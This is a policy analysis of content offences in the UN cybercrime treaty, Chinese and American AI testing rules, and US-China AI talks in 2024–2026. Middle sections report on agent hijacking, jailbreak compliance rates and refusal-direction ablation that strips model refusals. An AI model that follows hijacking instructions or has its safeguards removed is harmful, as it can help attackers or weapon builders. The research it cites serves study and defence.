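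The article on genocide denial resembled a clause that European democracies had put in the Budapest protocol, so governments on both sides of the dispute were willing to punish some opinions about history. They disagreed about which ones and about how far a global treaty should go.

By May 2023 the draft had shrunk to about a dozen crimes, according to Lawfare, although some delegates tried to restore others that September. The Russian delegate argued that the General Assembly had asked for a "comprehensive" treaty, so a short list did not meet the committee's mandate. Negotiators also disagreed over the article on scope. The *Working document of the informal open-ended meeting on Group 4* (2023), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which ran the talks, marks which governments wanted each phrase. Thirteen governments, including China, India, Russia, Iran and Pakistan, wanted to delete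 the words that limited investigation and prosecution to the listed offenses, a change that would have let the treaty apply to other crimes.

A State Department official told reporters during the talks that the United States would vote against the treaty unless negotiators narrowed its scope and added human-rights protections, according to The Record. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced seven votes to try to remove such protections. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that no earlier negotiation on a UN crime convention had needed a vote. Only about twenty countries sided with Iran each time. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on December 24, 2024.

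The final text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has eleven articles on offenses. Five cover attacks on systems and data, such as illegal access and interception. The others cover forgery, theft and fraud, child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, the distribution of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. None of the eleven criminalizes political opinion. The text also states that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Earlier UN crime conventions had no such clause.

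How well a closed list works depends on how tightly the drafters define each item. The article on fraud applies only if the deception causes a loss of property and the deceiver intends a dishonest gain, so it would not cover a false rumor about a minister. Critics objected that the article covers any deception that makes people do something they would not otherwise do, which sounds broad enough to catch security researchers, but that description leaves out those two conditions. The article on illegal access is looser because it lets states decide whether to require proof of a dishonest or criminal purpose. A government could therefore use a hacking charge against a journalist who obtained leaked files.

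### Evidence-sharing and political prosecutions

Dropping the content offenses did not settle the argument, because the treaty was also meant to help governments get electronic evidence from abroad. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) explains that many governments mainly wanted this help, and they obtained wide powers to collect such evidence.

Suppose a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, and a critic there uses an email account hosted by a company abroad. The treaty has a closed list of offenses that states must outlaw, and insulting a president isn't on it. But the treaty also provides for states to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as an offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police can therefore ask the host country for the emails and ask it to keep the request secret. Every party must also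 give its own authorities the power to order companies to preserve and hand over data, and these powers apply to evidence of any crime.

*Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, by the American free-speech organization FIRE, adds that governments might raise their penalties for speech to reach the four-year threshold. One of its examples is a Malaysian bill with sentences of up to seven years for computer-made content that falsely looks authentic, if the author intends to break another law. The offense would clearly pass the threshold, but the bill's timing is weak evidence that the treaty caused it, since governments had written harsh speech laws long before 2024.

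The treaty contains safeguards. A government can refuse a request if it has good reason to believe the purpose is to punish somebody for political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law, so Canada would not have to hand over the critic's emails. These clauses only help when the country that holds the data wants to use them, and two governments that jail critics may be glad to cooperate with each other. They could do that without a UN treaty, but a standard procedure makes it easier. Police could also dishonestly describe the critic as a fraud suspect, and a well-meaning official abroad may approve the request.

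The treaty's general safeguards, including independent review and limits on the length of surveillance, apply only "as appropriate" and according to each state's own laws. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-speech organization, objected that the human-rights clause binds states only to obligations they already have. This matters for China, which has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting free expression.

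Supporters can reply that the Budapest Convention gives police very similar powers, which also cover any crime with electronic evidence. The treaties differ most in who can join. Any UN member can join the new one. To join the Budapest Convention, a country outside the Council of Europe generally needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties, who review its laws first. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think this process assures a minimum legal standard, but Tunisia joined in 2024 while jailing critics under a decree that allows five years in prison for spreading false news online.

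An agreement on catastrophic AI risk would need China, so it couldn't rely on selective membership to guard against political use. Any such protection would have to be part of the duties the agreement sets out.

### Ratification and the return of the content offenses

The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It had more than 90 signatories by the end of September 2026, including China, Russia, Britain, France and the European Union. Canada signed in July, and India and Norway on September 25, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

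Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they contradict Islamic law and its own legislation and social values. The United States had limited the equivalent article of the Budapest Convention because of free speech. Countries therefore needed exceptions for different reasons even on child abuse, the subject on which negotiators agreed most readily.

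The United States welcomed the finished text of the UN cybercrime treaty in August 2024 and joined the consensus in the General Assembly that December, but it has not signed. SC Media's *US absence from UN Cybercrime Treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse* reports that the State Department's only comment on the Hanoi ceremony was that the country "continues to review the treaty". FIRE found the position unchanged in 2026. The closed list and the safeguards kept the United States from voting no but have not persuaded it to join.

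States are again proposing content offenses. In February 2024 Russia proposed an additional protocol for crimes that the convention would leave out, and the General Assembly later told the negotiating committee to draft one. Russia's June 2026 draft covers extremism, public disorder and offenses involving historical content, and includes a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. China's August 2026 proposal would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes both proposals and the resistance to them. The European Union wants any new offense to be narrow and specific to computers, and Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap. The United States considers the talks premature because the convention is not yet in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN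 Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

The convention must have at least 60 parties before their conference can consider adopting a protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it. American companies would therefore not have to follow a Chinese rule on false information. But states that outlawed false information under a UN protocol could cite the protocol as an international standard, and could seek evidence for prosecutions if the penalty was four years or more. In 2003 European governments used an optional protocol to keep speech offences out of a treaty that the United States wanted to join. Russia and China are now seeking one to add speech offences to the UN convention, which had left them out.

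### Who joined which agreement

| Agreement | Treatment of content | United States | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Main text leaves out racist speech | Party | Outside |
| Budapest protocol (2003) | Covers racist speech | Outside | Outside |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreement (2009) | Treats harmful information as a threat | Outside | Parties |
| Revised telecommunication regulations (2012) | Carve-out, with an article on spam | Refused to sign | Signed |
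| UN expert norms (2015) | Mostly leaves content aside | Accepted | Accepted |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Closed list, with wide evidence powers | Has not signed | Signed, not ratified |

Only one of these agreements was accepted by all three of the United States, China and Russia, and it is voluntary. But the three do share binding treaties on crime. All of them belong to the UN conventions on organized crime (2000) and corruption (2003), which governments negotiated fairly smoothly. Relations were better then, and neither subject required anyone to define harmful speech.

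During the negotiations on the cybercrime convention, technology companies proposed limiting its evidence powers to the offenses it lists. The police in the earlier example could then have used the treaty to trace a hacker but not to read a critic's emails. Many governments would have disliked this limit, because they wanted the treaty to help them get evidence of other crimes. Negotiators of a narrow agreement on AI would have less reason to want such broad powers, and they could limit any duty to keep or share user records to the hazards the agreement names.

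## Political content and catastrophic risk in the same AI rules and models

Any agreement limited to catastrophic AI risk would have to work with rules and models that already deal with political content too. One Chinese standard covers both software vulnerabilities and incitement against the socialist system. American officials scored a Chinese developer's models on security flaws and political slant in the same report. The training that makes a chatbot refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas may also make it refuse to answer a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Engineers can't always remove a model's political behavior as cleanly as negotiators of the UN cybercrime treaty could delete an article they disliked.

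### The meaning of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it blurs a distinction that English-speaking specialists often draw between preventing accidents and stopping attackers. China's generative AI standard uses "security" in its own English title, while CSET's translators mostly wrote "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. A reader cannot tell from either English word that the problems include criticism of the political system. "Information security" in Russian and Chinese treaty drafts is similarly broad.

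It is hard to measure agreement by comparing official documents, because two governments can both worry about harmful output and have different output in mind. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages, sorted passages by the risk they discussed, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Reading the originals protected them from simple mistranslation, but not from this difference in meaning. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, and a main American source was an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

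In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so. They also see growing official attention to weapons and loss of control. Both observations can be true because the two concerns mostly appear in different Chinese documents. The China Media Project warns of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of safety and names Sheehan and Singer among the researchers who have encouraged it, but its view is closer to theirs than this suggests.

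### How the Chinese standard tests a chatbot

Political content is most prominent in the standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard supports the registration that companies must complete with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a public chatbot. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The totals below are based on those minimums.

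| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| Failures in specialized services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity or social stability. Others, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would worry companies in most countries. A company must have at least 2,000 questions in total, so it can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

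The Standardization Administration of China also requires two sets of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The chatbot should refuse the first set and answer the second, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. To pass, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. The regulators evidently want chatbots to discuss Chinese politics acceptably rather than avoid it altogether, which depends on trained answers as well as refusals.

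The 31 risks do not explicitly include loss of control, self-replication or help with making weapons. Instructions for making a pathogen would probably count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or some other illegal content, but the standard doesn't require testers to ask for them, so a chatbot could pass without being asked about pathogens.

Adding weapons as a thirty-second risk would not fix this, because the pass marks are too lenient. If a chatbot has an independent 95 percent chance of refusing each request for help with a pathogen, the chance that at least one of 14 requests succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. A censor can tolerate an occasional frank answer about Tiananmen, since censorship works by making information hard for most people to find, but one complete answer about a weapon may be enough for a capable person to cause serious harm. Weapons tests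 would need their own questions and a much stricter pass mark, which is a technical reason to separate them from the political tests even if nobody objected to the politics.

### Content risks in China's broader frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, including deepfakes, the spread of nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge, carbon emissions and AI self-awareness. Sheehan and Singer see in it the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society.

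Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory grouped these aims together, writing on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily (2025). An American negotiator could accept the aim of human survival and much of the national security aim, but officials also commonly cite "social stability" to justify suppressing protest.

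The framework is still easier to separate into parts than the standard, because it pairs specific risks with specific countermeasures. It proposes limiting weapons knowledge by keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. It proposes guarding against loss of control with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and with humans making the final decision at critical stages. A drafter could copy these pairs and leave out those that deal with content.

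The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, addresses both political content and catastrophic risk. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. That language could cover a covert propaganda campaign or an American chatbot that accurately describes Chinese prisons to a user in Shanghai. The initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation against its misuse by terrorists. A narrow agreement could repeat the sentences on human control and terrorism almost word for word and omit the one on public opinion. But these are statements of principle, and Beijing would give up little by signing them again.

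### Which Chinese duties could move unchanged

| Duty | Source | Use in a narrow agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Audit software and check models for hidden backdoors | Standard | Unchanged |
| Separate training systems from public ones and keep backups | Standard | Unchanged |
| Monitor inputs for attacks on the model | Standard | Unchanged in purpose, but the company examines what users type |
| Reassess a model after a major update | Standard | Needs a different list of risks |
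| Filter training data | Standard | Needs a different list of forbidden material |
| Test refusals | Standard | Needs new questions and stricter pass marks |
| Suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material | Standard | Needs a narrow definition of "forbidden" |
| Exclude data on weapons from training | Framework 2.0 | Nearly unchanged, but needs a definition of "sensitive" data |
| Provide an emergency stop and keep humans in charge | Framework 2.0 | Nearly unchanged, but needs technical detail |

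The parts of the standard that could move unchanged are mostly ordinary computer security. They are useful because they help prevent theft, and a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But they would not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The duties that deal directly with catastrophic risk come from Framework 2.0, and both that framework and its successor are only guidance.

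Beijing could turn that guidance into a separate weapons standard fairly quickly. Four months after the first framework appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards for carrying it out. A week after the second framework, it issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, though these don't explicitly address the most advanced models. Three days later, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Chinese officials therefore have a working procedure for writing a standard without political tests. It is less certain that the CAC, whose main job has been controlling content, would want such a standard.

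### "Woke AI" and the American evaluation of DeepSeek

The United States also has rules on the political output of AI, though they are much weaker. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that developers should not build into a model's answers. Contracts must let the government charge a company for removing a model that breaks the terms.

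The order governs only what the government buys. A company can ignore it and still sell any chatbot it likes to the public, whereas a Chinese company needs the CAC's approval to launch one. However, a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two, and somebody in government has to decide which answers are neutral. Civil libertarians have reason to dislike this. But the order causes little difficulty for a narrow agreement on catastrophic risk, because it contains no duties on weapons or loss of control, and Washington could keep or repeal it without changing how models are tested for weapons risks.

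The mixing is more obvious in the US government's evaluations of Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order, called for tests of their capabilities and their alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The work went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

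CAISI published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three findings that matter here:

- In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details.
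- When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The rates behind the last finding were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched misleading party lines in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. Those figures don't support iHLS's statement that DeepSeek's answers "consistently" reflected party narratives. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. If the model answered every question once in each language, about 10 English answers and 23 Chinese ones matched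 the party lines.

CAISI's publication also had a commercial and political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), in Foreign Affairs, cites the same 12-fold and 94 percent figures as a reason for the two countries to work together on testing. Cooperation on testing is better suited to open-weight models, because a warning to American buyers doesn't stop anyone abroad from downloading them.

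CAISI measured security flaws and party narratives separately, so it could have left out the narrative score without changing any other result. It chose to publish them together, and Washington could quickly reverse that choice. Until it does, Chinese officials can fairly object that the American agency best placed to compare weapons-related AI tests with theirs also grades the politics of Chinese models.

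When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST again published a "CCP alignment score" alongside results in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented itself, and reproduced the developer's published scores to check for errors. NIST estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. Both governments therefore have reason to care about the safeguards on Chinese models, because if an American model can help someone build a weapon, a downloadable Chinese model may be able to do the same within a year.

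### How refusal training and filters work

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The model learns about viruses and about Tiananmen from whatever documents the developer has left in. To teach the model to refuse requests, the developer then pairs prompts with preferred responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. Many developers also have people or another model rank several answers, and reward the model for answers like those ranked highest.

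This procedure works the same way for any subject. A training file might pair a request for a pathogen protocol with a refusal on one line and a question about Tiananmen with a refusal on the next. The model also generalizes, so it will refuse similar requests that are not in the file. This is useful against a weapon builder who rephrases a question, but it can also make the model refuse a historian or a vaccine researcher.

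An output filter is a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's draft answer and can block it. The simplest kind looks for keywords. China's standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A more capable filter, called a classifier, estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category and blocks it if that likelihood is above a chosen level. The standard calls for classifiers that cover all 31 risks.

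Filters usually run on the company's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get them. The effects of refusal training, however, stay in the model's parameters. The China Media Project got DeepSeek's answer on Uyghur culture through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rather than through DeepSeek's own chatbot. This suggests at least some of the political control was in the model itself.

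### Whether political and hazard refusals are separable

Researchers can partly see how a model refuses. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) recorded these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in that space. When they removed this direction from a model's internal numbers, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. This worked in 13 open-weight models, including Chinese ones from the Qwen and Yi families.

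If political refusals used exactly the same direction, nobody could remove them this way without also removing the refusals about weapons. Suppose instead that hazard refusals depend on a direction h and political refusals on a direction p, both of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Removing p from h leaves h − cp, and the part of this that still points along h is

1 − c².

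The hazard signal keeps 91 percent of its strength if c is 0.3, but only 19 percent if c is 0.9. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and an engineer could measure it for any model whose parameters are available.

Later experiments suggest that refusal has more than one part. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that each affect it. In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Hannah Cyberey and David Evans studied smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering, but on some sensitive questions they skip it and give a stock reply. Cyberey and Evans found a separate direction for this "thought suppression" and could remove censorship by pushing the model the opposite way. The political answers thus seem to rely partly on a separate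 mechanism, although this doesn't establish that someone could remove it and leave every weapons refusal intact.

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China. The company reported that the model now answered political questions and still reasoned as well as before. An inspector would want to know whether the retraining also made the model less likely to refuse requests about weapons, which reasoning scores don't measure.

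*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3, a version that DeepSeek had trained further, and Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's model. It found signs of political censorship in DeepSeek's version but not in Perplexity's. However, a copy of Perplexity's model compressed to save memory again gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party. The retraining had apparently hidden the political behavior without removing it. Safety training could be just as fragile, so a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about a compressed or altered copy.

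Political training may also affect tasks that have nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained no sensitive terms, and in about 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this. If the result holds up, weapons or security tests that leave out forbidden subjects could miss faults that appear only when a prompt mentions one.

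Together these experiments suggest that a model's political answers can be partly separated from its weapons refusals. Developers can change the political answers without rebuilding the model, but other behavior may change too, so they would have to repeat the weapons test afterward. This may be enough for a treaty, which needs each finished model to refuse weapons requests reliably but doesn't need the political refusals to be removed.

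### Whether Chinese models guard both equally well

The 2025 evidence suggests that Chinese developers put more effort into political control than into preventing hazards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave the official answer when the China Media Project asked about Uyghur culture. In CAISI's test, the same model complied with nearly every malicious request when testers used a common jailbreak. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) found in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* that Chinese models refused political questions about China far more often than American models did.

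The China Media Project asked its questions plainly, while CAISI used a jailbreak, so their results are not directly comparable. A fair test would use the same jailbreak for political questions and malicious requests. The political safeguards might then fail as easily as the others. CAISI's malicious requests also covered more than weapons.

Chinese evaluators have also found weaknesses in AI models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had too little protection against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank accepted that loss of control was a real risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

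These evaluations also show that people in China can test for catastrophic risk separately from political content. Concordia AI, a group that researches AI safety in China, runs a monitoring platform that scores models from 15 leading American and Chinese developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform does not score political content, so its results are already close to what a narrow agreement would need.

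Model safety has changed since CAISI's first tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. These trends cover the platform's models generally, not only the Chinese ones. A column in the Jewish World Review cites Concordia's finding that Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, and that monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced models grew by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. This growth means that more Chinese researchers work on hazards unrelated to party doctrine, though it doesn't necessarily mean safer products.

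### Whether sharing safety methods helps censors

Critics of cooperation can point out that a good safety method works on any subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one such method. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of request in ordinary language, mainly about chemical weapons. They then had a language model generate many examples of each kind and trained filters on them. In an automated test, the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A censor could follow the same steps with a list about Tiananmen.

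The usual reply is that censors already have what they need. Chinese companies have spent years using the filters and tests that their regulators require. Anthropic also published its method, so Chinese engineers can read it without a treaty. This reply seems right for basic filters, and a ban on official cooperation would deny Beijing very little there.

The argument is less convincing for resistance to jailbreaks, where CAISI found DeepSeek weak. A student who tricks a chatbot into discussing Tiananmen may use the same technique as someone who wants a recipe for nerve gas. If American specialists helped Chinese companies fix this weakness, they could block both requests. Public safety would gain more from this than Beijing would, because Beijing can tolerate some leaks and can also punish the student. But the student would lose a way to discuss Tiananmen, and supporters of cooperation should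 acknowledge that.

The harm depends on what the United States and China share. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends discussing how to test models and build external safeguards, while withholding specific attack techniques, dangerous biological knowledge and anything that exposes a model's inner workings. One of its examples is a laboratory study that measures whether people with an AI assistant perform harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments better than people without one. Such a study would not help a censor, but discussing content filters, which the article also recommends, would.

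Its advice protects trade and military secrets by keeping cooperation general. To avoid aiding censorship, it may be safer to share something specific. Censors can adapt a general method for building filters to any subject, but a finished filter that recognizes only pathogen protocols can't recognize a dissident's essay. Governments that share a finished filter, however, risk showing weapon builders what its designers consider dangerous, because anyone who has the filter can try thousands of phrases and see which ones it blocks.

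## The American–Chinese government talks on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China would have to meet regularly before they could compare test results or decide which safety methods to share, but until recently they rarely met. They held one official dialogue on AI risks in May 2024 and the next in September 2026. By then the two presidents were meeting every few months, and their trade negotiators had AI on the agenda along with tariffs and farm goods.

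### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. In separate summaries of the meeting, the United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round under President Biden.

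When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they agreed on one statement about AI, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written summaries. The promise required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer, and it came with no means of verification.

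At the same meeting, Xi listed four red lines for Washington: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to develop. He was willing to make a commitment on nuclear weapons but ruled out any challenge on political freedom. The Lima sentence had the form of a narrow agreement, though a very small one, because it covered one hazard and left out speech.

The two governments then went almost two years without formally discussing AI risks. Specialists outside government kept meeting in unofficial "Track II" dialogues. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West.

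### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that on May 19 Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted at the time that the White House had made no formal announcement.

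Americans learned about the plan mainly from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Beijing shared the worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), but the Chinese announcement didn't describe an agenda. The Next Web noted that neither government had said on the record what the "standard guardrails" under discussion would cover.

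China would find it difficult to fully accept Bessent's stated aim. Several leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone, including terrorists, can download. A strict ban on non-state actors having powerful models would end this practice, but a requirement that developers test models for weapons uplift before publishing them would allow it to continue. The disagreement would be about business and technology rather than speech.

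Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They began after about eighteen weeks.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

On September 20, 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations that also covered AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin. Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said He Lifeng and Bessent had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The spokesman's list of other business, reprinted by Wallstreetcn, included tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier truce.

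China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. This wording is weak evidence of how the talks went, because the Commerce Ministry used almost the same adjectives two months later for a meeting about farm goods.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Late on September 25, the White House published a fact sheet that promised a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

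The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, but Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain. In early December Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, was still urging them to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents to report.

The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement and later Chinese reports kept the ordinary word for AI. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so officials can talk without confusion, but either term could cause problems in a binding text. Specialists normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than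 people, so a company could argue that a chatbot that helps somebody culture a pathogen doesn't qualify. "AI" would be too broad for a narrow agreement, which would need to leave out face recognition and the software that ranks posts on social media.

### Shenzhen and the round planned for November 27

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a plan to share methods for testing models before release. The plan was closer to a duty on developers than anything in the September fact sheet, but he didn't say that either government would require its companies to use those methods.

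Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

The American claims went further. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from that interview, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and another that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

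No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. A week later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding covers more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but the Lima commitment is firmer because both governments wrote it down.

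On November 20, Trump separately told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American companies. According to VOA, he had also promised at the summit in Shenzhen to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

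| Commitment | How Washington expressed it | How Beijing expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Written summary | Written summary |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Officials' remarks, then a fact sheet in September | Foreign Ministry announcement |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Fact sheet | Government statement |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent's prepared speech | General call for communication on AI safety |
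| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | General call to keep AI under human control |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks to reporters | General call for coordination |

On November 21 the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27 and were preparing it through the trade channel. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken place. On December 3 the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

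Officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the round for practical reasons, since November 27 was the day after Thanksgiving. China's Commerce Ministry announced the results of the farm talks in Beijing the day after they ended but apparently said nothing about the AI round, which suggests a delay. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but had not yet done so early that month.

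### Whether anyone raised speech or surveillance

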